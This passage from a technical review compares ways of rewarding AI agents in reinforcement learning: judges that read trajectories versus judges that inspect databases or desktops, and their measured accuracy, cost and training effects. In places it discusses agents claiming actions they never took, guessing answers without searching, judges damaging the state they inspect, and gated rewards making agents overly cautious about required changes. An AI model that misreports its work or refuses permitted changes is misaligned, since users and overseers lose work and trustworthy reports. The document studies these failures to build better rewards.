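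If *C* is 0, a language-model judge grades the quality of the teaching. It reads the conversation, the tools' outputs, the saved files and the final records, but not the program's findings. Correctness makes up half of its score *J*, completeness a quarter, grounding in the evidence 15% and clarity 10%. The judge must cite specific items of evidence for its scores. The final reward is

$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

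The run with the conditional-probability handout gets 0 however good the handout is, and the developer doesn't pay for a judge call.

With GRPO, this hard gate mainly affects how runs rank. Suppose one run produces an excellent handout but changes the profile without permission, with *T* = 1, *P* = 0.8 and *J* = 1. Another leaves the profile alone but does weaker work, with *T* = 2/3, *P* = 1 and *J* = 0.6. Without the gate, the first would earn 0.93 and the second 0.76, so training would favour the run that damaged the profile. The gate cuts the first run's reward to 0. It makes no difference in a group that contains only perfect runs and runs like the first one, because after GRPO's normalisation a gap of 0.07 gives the same advantages as a gap of 1.

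A gate can also encourage too much caution. A run that commits no violation can in principle earn up to 0.65 without achieving any of the required results, and training reinforces that run if every other run in the group commits a violation.

The choice between a gate and a judge that weighs everything depends partly on which is more likely to be wrong. If a contract forbids a change that the user actually requested, the program gives 0 to every run that makes it, and the judge can't correct the mistake. AWM's judge could correct it, but it could also accept a run that did real damage. Wang, Su and colleagues trained a single model with the complete formula, so their experiment can't show how much the gate contributes. They handle technical faults more carefully than AWM does, because they leave runs with runtime or snapshot errors out of training instead of scoring them 0.

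### When a model infers the state

Building an environment with a real database can take a lot of work. AppWorld required about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). The paper's alternative, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, was developed at PayPal and uses a language model to work out what the database would contain.

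Each test scenario lists the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial records, the expected final records, and how the agent should behave. Language models simulate the user and the tools. After every tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the interaction so far and writes down the current state, called the proxy state. An action such as adding $200 to a balance changes the proxy state only if the tool's output reports success. At the end, a judge compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the expected outcome.

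This method can catch errors that leave evidence in the trajectory. If an agent moves reservation K7N2 instead of K7M2, the tracker should record the change under K7N2, and the judge can see that it doesn't match the expected records. The same comparison can expose a refund that the agent announced but never issued, or one for the wrong amount. The judge is less likely to misread the evidence because the tracker condenses a long conversation into a short list of records and the scenario specifies the correct result.

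The tracker works only from the initial records and the trajectory, so it can't recover evidence missing from them. It would record a booking change as saved when it had been lost, leave out a change that went through despite a timeout error, and miss a cancelled return flight that no tool output mentions. A judge that relies on an inferred state is still a trajectory-only judge, even though the list it reads looks like database contents.

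These failures can't occur in the PayPal simulation, because the simulated tools read from the proxy state and no other database exists. They would matter if a developer used the same tracker with a live service.

Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with human experts more than 90% of the time, but agreement on goal completion may be lower. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and the judge and both experts all gave the same answer about goal completion in 82.7% of cases. All three agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the simulated tools had made something up, and equally often on whether the simulated user had. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the "more than 90%" claim. Three-way agreement also falls when the experts disagree with each other, so the judge may have agreed with each expert about goal completion more than 82.7% of the time.

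In a separate test, three people reviewed 50 states that the tracker inferred during conversations, and a majority judged 92% of them correct. The reviewers checked whether each state followed from the interaction, so neither test measures how often an inferred state would differ from a real database.

The results also depended on the choice of judge. When GPT-5 ran the simulation and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the runs, the success rates of five agents were 5 to 12 percentage points lower than in the original set-up. The agents' ranking stayed the same, so the method may be more reliable for comparing agents than for deciding whether an individual run deserves a reward.

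Chuang and colleagues also used the judge to select runs for training. An open model's success rate rose from 65.6% to 67.1% when it was trained to imitate its own approved runs, and to 77.3% when it was trained to imitate approved runs by GPT-5. The same judge selected the runs and measured the improvement, so a consistent mistake in its judgments could affect both.

### Checking what the agent looked up

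A state diff can't show whether an agent answered a question responsibly. If a user asks whether anyone has written a report on an outage, the agent can answer "no" without searching and still be right. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) therefore checks the agent's search as well as its answer. A program compares the log of searches, opened documents and citations with a contract that specifies where the agent should have looked and what it was allowed to see. The software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person reviews it.

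GroundEval has three types of question. "Silence" questions ask whether something happened, "perspective" questions ask whether a particular person could have known a fact on a given date, and "counterfactual" questions ask whether one event led to another. The total score combines a score for the answer with one for the search:

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{search}})(1 - v)^2$$

The weights *w*<sub>a</sub> and *w*<sub>t</sub> are 0.3 and 0.7 for silence questions, 0.4 and 0.6 for perspective questions, and 0.5 each for counterfactual ones. The violation rate *v* reflects how often the agent used information that was off limits or from after the date in question. A violation rate of 50% reduces the score to a quarter.

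In one silence question, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find out whether a page involving a certain employee had been created on a company wiki on a given date. It answered that no such page existed, but had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. The answer scored 0 and the search 0.273, for a total of 0.191. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 rated the same reply 0.90 and 0.85.

Those two models were reply-only judges. A trajectory-only judge could have checked which pages the agent opened, but it might not have identified the page that mattered without the contract, which specifies it.

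Flynt's results also show how little a judge can learn from an answer alone. On 39 silence questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers averaged 0.487 when it couldn't consult any documents and 0.359 when it could search, so a reward based only on these answers would have favoured guessing.

The penalty for violations doesn't always appear to work as described. In a perspective question, the agent opened meeting transcripts that were off limits to the employee, and the program counted seven violations. The answer scored 0 and the search 0.384, so the total before any penalty would be 0.6 × 0.384, or 0.230. Flynt reports the same total after the penalty.

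GroundEval reads the agent's log rather than the final state, so it can't detect a lost booking change. It also can't check information that the agent received in its prompt rather than through a recorded tool call. Flynt uses the scores for evaluation, not training. If the formula were used as a training reward, an agent that did the required search but answered incorrectly could still receive up to 0.7 on a silence question.

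## Judges compared with and without access to the environment

A judge with access to the environment can find evidence missing from the trajectory, but it can also look in the wrong place or misread what it finds. Several studies have measured how access affects judges' overall accuracy on finished runs with known outcomes, often by testing the same model with and without it.

### The same model with and without tools

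Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories for *AJ-Bench*, covering web search, data systems (files and databases) and office software. For the data and office tasks, they rebuilt each run's final state by replaying the recorded actions in a fresh environment. The judge could inspect that state with 14 tools for files, 9 for databases or 15 for the desktop. For search tasks, it had 22 tools and could open web pages to check the agent's claims.

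The scores are F1 values, which combine precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Shi and colleagues tested two models both ways on the whole benchmark. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | Trajectories | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
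| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both averages by about 13 points. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 also beat all 13 models that Shi and colleagues tested without tools, but GPT-5 mini did not. The best of the 13 was Gemini 3 Pro, at 75.1.

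The average weights all seven categories equally, so the three office categories make up three-sevenths of it, although they contain only a fifth of the trajectories. GPT-5 mini gained an average of 24 points in the office categories and only about 5 in the other four. DeepSeek's gains were more even, at about 14 points in the office categories and 12 in the others.

The judges without tools may also have received less than a full trajectory. In the paper's example of a file task, the record lists the agent's tool calls but not their outputs. If the other records also omit outputs, some of the gain from tools came from recovering evidence that a full trajectory would have contained.

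F1 ignores correctly rejected failures, so a lenient judge can still score well. The paper's error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs were successes. A judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 62, slightly higher than either model achieved without tools. With tools, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 9% of the successful file runs, down from 30%, but it passed 49% of the failed ones, compared with 50% without tools. On database tasks, tools reduced the share of failed runs it passed from 70% to 57%. Its precision with tools was about 60% in both categories, so about two in five of its rewards would go to failed runs.

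DeepSeek's false-positive rate on deep web search rose from 21% to 36%, even though its F1 improved by 19 points. GPT-5 mini's results on spreadsheets are more encouraging for training, because its false-positive rate fell from 37% to 9%.

### Where access didn't help

Shi and colleagues tried four more models on broad search, files and slides, and tools improved 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The software that runs the judge also affects its score. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 51.1 on broad search when run in ReAct, a framework that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action. That was almost 10 points below its score without tools.

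The 95% confidence intervals with and without tools overlap for 6 of the 14 comparisons in the table. These intervals reflect only how much the judge's results varied over three runs on the same trajectories. They don't account for the small number of trajectories in some categories, such as the 24 for text documents.

Letting the judge take more turns raised its scores, especially when the turn limit was low. More reasoning raised them less consistently. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 at the low reasoning setting to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

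Most of the remaining mistakes came after the judge had checked the environment. On file tasks, only about 7% of DeepSeek's errors came from failing to call the right tool, while 56% came from misinterpreting a tool's output and 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge correctly found that one copy of each pair was still in the original folder and considered the correct reading of the task, but it then wrongly accepted the agent's interpretation as defensible.

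### How VeriCUA chooses its checks

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The judge reads the request, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each satisfied, violated or unresolved. The run counts as a success if every check is satisfied and as a failure if any check is violated.

In all other cases the judge sends the unresolved checks to a probe, a second model that operates the live desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The probe can take up to 15 steps and returns a new status for the checks it resolved, with screenshots as evidence. The judge then updates its verdict and can request one more round.

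The wording of a check can determine whether the probe finds anything. One task required speaker notes on every slide. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, had the probe compare all the slides, and it kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. VeriCUA's judge had the same probe look for a slide without notes, since one would prove that the run had failed. In another task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console feature. VeriCUA's check named the menu containing the setting, and the probe confirmed the setting in two steps. When another judge's check left out the location, the probe searched for nine steps and never found the setting.

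The judge first learned from about 1,270 examples in which a larger model, Kimi K2.6, had reached the correct verdict. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| Judge's verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the judge's chance of being right without probing and *p*<sub>1</sub> its chance with probing. Leaving unresolved verdicts aside, the expected rewards are 1.7*p*<sub>0</sub> − 0.7 and *p*<sub>1</sub> − 0.3, so probing pays when

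$$p_1 > 1.7\,p_0 - 0.4$$

If the probe always revealed the truth, the judge should use it whenever its chance of being right without it is below about 82%.

### Why each final state allows one attempt

Training a judge with GRPO would normally involve having it verify the same run several times and comparing the results. An agent can repeat a task because the software resets the desktop to a saved starting point. The judge, however, starts from the state in which the agent left the desktop, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state. Two desktops can look identical in a screenshot but differ in an unsaved edit. The first verification can also change the desktop before the second begins.

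Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge verify each final state once. Their training method, REINFORCE++, compares the reward with the average for a batch of different runs. The single attempt is also why the reward depends on probing, because the training program can't compare verdicts reached with and without the probe on the same run.

The restriction comes from live desktops rather than from judging in general, because a program can make as many identical copies of Agent World Model's databases as needed.

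### What mattered more than model size

Wang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own checking programs on 414 desktop runs from OSWorld, 100 phone runs from MobileWorld and 100 browser runs from WebArena-Verified. All the judges in the table could use the probe for up to two rounds. The judges labelled "prompted" had instructions but no special training.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
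|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, prompted | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
| MiniCPM-V 1B, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

On average, the prompted judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all agreed with the programs in 68% to 70% of cases. Adding two worked examples to the prompts of the two largest made little difference. Training raised the 4B judge's agreement to 74.08%, and even the trained 1B judge outperformed every prompted one.

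Wang and colleagues conclude that strategy, not size, is the key to reliable rewards. The average scores support this conclusion better than the desktop results do. On OSWorld, GPT-5.4 scored 8 points higher than the prompted 4B model and about the same as the trained one. Its average is low because it did poorly on phone and browser tasks. Size also mattered among the smallest models, as the prompted 1B judge's scores show. Training made up for a lack of size, most clearly on OSWorld, the source of the training tasks. The 4B judge's gain on WebArena-Verified was 1.25 points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs.

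Other tests also suggest that the choice of checks matters. Agreement on OSWorld stayed at about 82% when a 4-billion-parameter probe replaced the 35-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues also examined 33 runs in which the trajectory lacked the deciding evidence but the probe could have reached it. When VeriCUA chose the checks, 61.9% of the probe's actions went towards relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 chose them. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 verdicts were correct.

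One experiment measured the value of access itself by limiting how often the trained 4B judge could probe the environment. On OSWorld, the judge's verdicts matched the true outcome 74.09% of the time with no probing and 82.00% with two rounds, and most of the gain came from the first round. This gain may overstate what the evidence added, because the judge had learned to answer "uncertain" and ask for help. Without a probe, such cases stay unresolved, and an unresolved verdict never matches the true outcome.

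### Earlier judges that probe

Three earlier systems also let a judge inspect the environment after the run. In one of them, *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a general model plans what to look for and a phone agent looks for it. If the task was to take two photos, the planner might tell the phone agent to open the gallery and find the new ones. Over more than 3,000 runs, ProRe's verdicts were 93.7% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that read only the trajectory.

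Planning the probing task accounted for much of that gain. In a test of ProRe's parts, accuracy was 88.8% without probing and 89.5% when a simple fixed prompt produced the probing task. The fixed prompt reduced false positives from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs but raised false negatives from 3.4% to 7.9%. Having the general model plan the task raised accuracy to 91.4%, and also summarising the evidence as a list of claims raised it to 93.1%.

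VAGEN, from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), uses a single agent that reads the trajectory and interacts with the environment when necessary. When Wang and colleagues ran it with the 4B model, it averaged 63.95% on their three benchmarks. Three judges that only read screenshots scored between 62.5% and 65.2% with the same model, so access to the environment made little difference here.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge, IRA, that writes down the conditions for success and tests each one with shell commands, tools for reading documents, or the mouse and keyboard. Compared with the same models without access to the environment, IRA raised accuracy on 321 desktop runs from 78.5% to 86.9% for GPT-5.5, from 76.3% to 85.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 78.8% to 85.0% for the open model Qwen3.6. The models without access saw only the first and last screenshots,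 so this comparison, too, is with judges that saw less than the full trajectory.

Access to the environment mainly helped IRA recognise successful runs. The best existing screenshot judge in the test wrongly passed 9 runs and wrongly failed 59, while IRA with GPT-5.5 wrongly passed 8 and wrongly failed 34. In one successful run, the agent had updated a spreadsheet through the command line, but the window still showed the old values. A judge limited to screenshots failed the run, while IRA opened the file and found the new values.

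As in ProRe, unguided access could make a judge too strict. When Qwen3.6 could only click around the desktop, without IRA's list of conditions or other tools, its precision rose but recall dropped sharply. Shi and colleagues suggest that a judge may treat its failure to find evidence as a sign that the task failed.

### Checking finished terminal work

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how access to the environment affects judging on command-line tasks. They replayed the commands from 445 recorded runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks, to rebuild each final state. One model listed the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's work, so the agent's account couldn't influence the list. Other models proposed, ran and reviewed a check for each requirement, and an ordinary program combined the results into a grade. The agent's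 recorded output wasn't accepted as evidence that a requirement about the final state had been met, and a check that failed to run never counted as a pass.

The test was to pick a successful run from each group of five. Only 36 groups contained both successes and failures. The system picked correctly in 30 of them, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts. The best published result for a transcript judge on these runs, with a different model, was about 28. When runs tied for first place, Sun and colleagues counted the pick as correct if any of the tied runs had succeeded, which may favour a system that sorts runs into a few grades. This kind of test also can't measure how often a judge would reward a failed run.

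The six misses had three causes, with two groups each:

- The system approved a failed run because its checks relied on data that the agent itself had produced or altered.
- It rejected the only successful run by reading a requirement too literally. One agent's program imported a standard Python module that wasn't among the libraries named in the task.
- It couldn't run the decisive checks. One of them needed an image-segmentation model that was unavailable in the isolated environment.

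### The cost in tokens and time

With GPT-5.5, a verdict from two screenshots took about 3,050 tokens. IRA's median was 14,900 tokens, about five times as many, but its mean was 59,500 because a few runs needed very long investigations. With Qwen3.6, IRA's mean was about 139,100 tokens, nearly 47 times as many as judging from screenshots took.

Better checks use fewer probe tokens. VeriCUA's 4B judge used 48% to 60% fewer than GPT-5.4 given worked examples, depending on the benchmark. These figures exclude the judges' own tokens, which cost much less for a small local model.

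ProRe costs about $0.06 per run, compared with less than $0.002 for the judge in Agent World Model. At ProRe's price, judging the 262,000 runs in ParaAgent's training would cost almost $16,000. The $0.06 seems to exclude the cost of the phone agent, because planning and claim analysis account for the whole amount.

Agent-as-a-Verifier is even slower, taking tens of minutes to check a run that the agent finished in about three minutes. That may be acceptable for choosing among a few finished solutions, but it would make it hard to check every run in training.

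### When the judge changes the state

A judge that can click and run commands can also damage the work it is inspecting. In one published example, IRA tried three times to close the video player VLC to check whether a setting would persist after a restart. The clicks missed, but closing a program can save or discard settings.

IRA's accuracy figures may not reflect such damage. Shi and colleagues ran the benchmark's checking program after the judge had finished, so they compared each verdict with the state the judge left behind. For the judges that only read screenshots, 171 of the 321 runs counted as successes. After IRA's inspections, the number was between 152 and 164, depending on the model. Differences between replays may explain part of the drop. But if a judge spoiled a successful run and then marked it as a failure, its verdict would count as correct, and in training the agent would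 lose a reward it had earned.

In VeriCUA's training, the checking program recorded the outcome before the probe started. The probe is also instructed not to save, edit or delete anything, but it could still do so by mistake. A tool that could only read the state would prevent this.

### Agreement with an imperfect answer key

VeriCUA's agreement figures and the results for Agent-as-a-Verifier both depend on a benchmark's checking program being correct. If the program is wrong, a judge whose better evidence leads it to the right verdict is marked wrong. One Terminal-Bench task asked for fast code to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector. The benchmark checked correctness on only one matrix of each size and passed an agent's solution. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the solution failed the task's stated condition. It rejected the solution,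 which counted as an error because the benchmark had passed it.

Shi and colleagues also had people label 100 new desktop runs and compared the labels with the verdicts of IRA using GPT-5.5. The judge passed 23 of the 29 runs that people labeled successes and none of the 71 they labeled failures. Five of the six successes it missed were in LibreOffice, where the judge often has to interpret a document's contents as well as find the file.

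## Training experiments with database-backed tools

Judges that check the environment usually classify finished runs more accurately, but this doesn't prove that their rewards produce better agents. To test that, researchers have to train the same agent with different rewards. For agents that use database-backed tools, the most direct test comes from the work on Agent World Model (AWM), the set of artificial environments built by Wang and colleagues.

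### Three rewards for the same tasks

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train three open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 14B). Limited computing power restricted them to 526 of their 1,000 environments, with 3,315 tasks. Each update used 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted for up to 96 updates. They trained each model with three different rewards:

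- A trajectory-only judge read the record of the run.
- Code alone compared the database before and after the run, checked the agent's final answer, and gave 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else.
- A state-grounded judge read the trajectory together with the code's findings.

They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that played no part in the training:

- BFCLv3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.
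- tau2-bench contains the simulated airline, retail and telecom customers that Advani's audit also used. Pass@1 is the average success rate over four attempts, and Pass@4 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of the four.
- MCP-Universe uses real tool servers for tasks such as finding locations, analysing financial data and searching the web.

All scores in the table are percentages.

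| Model | Reward | BFCLv3 | tau2-bench Pass@1 | tau2-bench Pass@4 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Trajectory-only judge | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code alone | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | State-grounded judge | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Trajectory-only judge | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
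| 8B | Code alone | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | State-grounded judge | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Trajectory-only judge | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code alone | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | State-grounded judge | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

Across three models with four scores each, training with the state-grounded judge led to a higher score than training with the trajectory-only judge in 11 of 12 comparisons and an equal score in the other. The lead was 4.7 to 12.6 points on BFCLv3 and 6.9 to 8.0 points on tau2-bench Pass@1. The state-grounded judge was also the only reward that improved all 12 scores over the untrained models.

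Code alone beat the trajectory-only judge in only four of the 12 comparisons, three of them with the 8B model, although Wang and colleagues write that it improves on that judge. With the 14B model it was worse on all four scores. Averaged over the three models, code alone was 2.6 points ahead on BFCLv3 and 0.3 ahead on Pass@1, but 1.9 behind on Pass@4 and 2.6 behind on MCP-Universe. Reading the database therefore reliably improved the reward only when a judge could combine the findings with the trajectory.

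### Why some agents got worse

Training with the trajectory-only judge barely changed the two smaller models' Pass@1 scores and lowered the 14B model's from 36.69 to 31.03. Training with code alone lowered the 14B model's score further, to 29.50. Training on false successes could explain the drop with the judge, but a confident closing message has no effect on the database comparison that the code makes. Part of the reason may be that the training tasks involve no conversation with a customer, which tau2-bench depends on, so training could have weakened a skill the larger model already had.

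To help separate the effect of the reward from that of the environment, Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the same tasks and tools but had GPT-5 invent the tools' responses. These agents did about as well as those trained with real databases and a trajectory-only judge, scoring higher in five of the 12 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. Wang and colleagues credit the databases with giving agents a more stable learning signal than simulated tools, but the scores suggest that much of this benefit appears only when the reward also draws on the database.

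### Could chance explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the 12 comparisons come from only three pairs of trained agents. If one agent happened to train well, several of its scores could rise together.

Random variation in the test attempts can't explain the Pass@1 gaps of around 7 points. The scores imply 278 tasks, or 1,112 attempts per agent, so this variation gives the difference between two agents a standard error of at most about 2 points.

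Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Wan and colleagues repeated training runs for computer-use agents and found a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. If AWM's runs vary as much, the state-grounded judge's average lead of 7.3 points on Pass@1 is more than four times its standard error. The 2.6-point lead of code alone on BFCLv3 would be only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. AWM's runs may vary more, however, because Wan and colleagues averaged each run's score over several tests during training.

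The differences on MCP-Universe are too small to be informative. The percentages imply 179 tasks, so each task is worth 0.56 percentage points. The agents trained with the state-grounded judge solved 12, 20 (at 8B) and 22 tasks, compared with 12, 19 and 19 for those trained with the trajectory-only judge.

The 14B model trained for only 32 updates of 64 tasks each, so it trained on at most 2,048 of the 3,315 tasks. Its lead on BFCLv3 was the smallest of the three, but the shorter training could explain this, so it isn't evidence that larger models depend less on state evidence. At 14B, the state-grounded judge led by 8 points on Pass@1 but by only four tasks out of 278 on Pass@4. The reward therefore seems mainly to have made this agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

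### What else differed between the rewards

Besides the database results, the state-grounded judge read the checking code and GPT-5's two texts on success and failure. GPT-5 could see the full initial database when it wrote the texts, so they could help a judge even without evidence from the final state, much as reference solutions helped the judge in AgentEvolver. The comparison doesn't include a judge given the texts but not the results, which would show how much the database evidence contributes.

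The comparison with code alone has a different problem, because only the state-grounded judge gives partial credit. If all 16 attempts at a task fail but four make some progress, the judge can reward those four, while code alone gives all 16 a zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of rewards for open-ended tasks, measures the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. Measuring this for AWM's three rewards would show how much learning was lost in this way with code alone.

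Bugs in the environments also put checking with code alone at a disadvantage. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of the 100 environments it examined, and estimated that bugs blocked 14% of tasks. In one published case, an agent tried to create a routine, and the database was identical before and after the run. A check that required a change would have failed the run, but the state-grounded judge accepted it because the trajectory showed that the agent had completed the task. Code alone might do better in a carefully tested environment with checks written by people.

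The results also depend on how much of the run's history the agent receives, a choice unrelated to the reward. In the main experiment, the agent received only the start of the run and its most recent turns, in both training and testing. With the full history, the 4B model scored 55.35 instead of 64.50 on BFCLv3, and its Pass@1 was 15.92 instead of 22.57. These scores are close to those of the untrained model, so a developer who adds database evidence to a different training setup may not see the same gains.

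Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 also came from short tasks. With the state-grounded judge, the 8B model's scores rose from 59.58 to 80.44 and from 58.03 to 72.39 in the two single-turn categories, but only from 43.88 to 45.00 on multi-turn tasks. The 4B model's multi-turn score didn't change. Wang and colleagues give only overall BFCLv3 scores for the other two rewards, so tau2-bench is better evidence about long tasks in which an agent changes stored records.

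The reward also had a flaw that database evidence couldn't fix. The 8B model's BFCLv3 score for resisting hallucination fell from 76.42 to 70.80. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for malformed tool calls, saying that the format rules encourage the agent to use tools and punish it for refusing. But without this penalty, more than 20% of actions still had format errors after 50 updates, and the share of completed tasks levelled off below 40%.

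*Agent-World* (2026), in which another group presents a competing set of training environments, also tested the 8B and 14B AWM agents. They had improved more broadly than agents trained with some other methods but had clear weaknesses on GitHub and Notion. Wang and colleagues had excluded MCP-Universe tasks that require logging in to those services. This test compares methods for building environments, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of the state-grounded reward can be reproduced.

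### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for any of the three rewards. Such a comparison would help test whether the state-grounded judge produced better agents because it made fewer mistakes. When they repeated the judging, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict on 9.2% of trajectories, but this test measures only consistency.

That test used trajectories from the 8B agent's training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges tested, changed its verdict on 18.0% of them. The test didn't include GPT-5, the judge used in training. It also didn't include a trajectory-only judge, so the results can't show whether database evidence makes verdicts more stable.

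Wang and colleagues also cite high agreement between models as a sign that the verdicts capture genuine completion. But the figures they report compare each judge only with itself. One of them, Fleiss' kappa, even implies that the judges differed. It corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Here *P* is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree, *q* is the share of verdicts that are "completed", and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge passed that share of runs at random. For GPT-5.1, *P* is 0.955 and *κ* is 0.891, so *q* must be about 0.29 or 0.71. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *P* is 0.918 and *κ* is 0.826, so *q* is about 0.38 or 0.62. The two judges passed different shares of runs, so they must have disagreed on some.

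The noise is probably harmless. Two verdicts by GPT-5.1 on the same trajectory disagreed only 4.5% of the time, and random errors at that rate barely affected training in the experiments on Python programs. Errors that the judge repeats every time are more dangerous, and a consistency test can't detect them.

### Training a tutor not to change the wrong records

Wang, Su and colleagues trained a tutoring agent based on Qwen3.8-27B using State-Verified Reinforcement Learning, in which a program can set the reward to zero before a judge evaluates the run. Training took 250 updates, with eight attempts at each of four tasks per update, or 8,000 runs in total.

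They tested the agent on InnoBench, their own set of 60 tasks, giving it three attempts at each. These tasks are separate from the 1,000 training tasks but cover the same 11 categories and use the same tools. A run counts as a strict success only if a judge approves the teaching content and a program confirms that the agent met all the requirements without a critical violation.

| Result | Before training | After training |
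|---|---|---|
| Strict success, weighted by category | 51.47% | 80.74% |
| Runs with strict success | 92 of 180 | 145 of 180 |
| Runs with approved teaching content | 169 of 180 | 168 of 179 |
| Runs that failed a required state check | 63 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Runs with a forbidden side effect | 84 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 23 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

The gain of 29.27 points has a 95% confidence interval of 21.80 to 36.64, which accounts for the small number of test tasks but not for variation between training runs, since there was only one run. The judge approved the same share of the content before and after training, so almost all the gain came from how the agent handled the student's records.

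The agent improved most where it had to leave records alone. Strict successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 on tasks that require only an explanation, and from 3 to 15 out of 15 on tasks that require reusing an existing exercise instead of creating a new one. The agent also learned to ask for missing information before saving a study plan, which raised successes on tasks that required this from 0 to 16 out of 21.

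It did worse on tasks that required a change. Successes fell from six out of six to four out of six in both profile updates and scheduling. A reward that drops to zero after a forbidden change could make an agent too cautious, but six runs per category are too few to establish this.

Diagnostic feedback, where the agent must update the student's record based on earlier work, stayed at 12 successes out of 30. In one run, a student returned to a Python exercise that had miscounted duplicate items. The trained agent explained the mistake correctly but updated the student's profile without first checking earlier records. Another model, InnoSpark 3.1, checked the records before making the same two kinds of change, and passed. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage. This makes it easier to teach an agent to avoid changes than to look first and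 make the right one.

The test uses the same kinds of check as the reward, so it measures how well the agent learned those rules. On eight outside benchmarks, none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The agent's score on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL-v4, a later version of the function-calling benchmark, rose from 50.88% to 54.50%, and the number of tau2-bench's 114 telecom tasks it solved fell from 102 to 100. The reward therefore doesn't seem to have damaged the agent's general abilities, but there is little evidence that it made the agent better at handling records elsewhere.

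### The missing comparison

Wang, Su and colleagues did not train any version that left out the state checks, the gate or the judge, and they leave those tests to future work. Their results show that the complete reward works, but not which parts are necessary.

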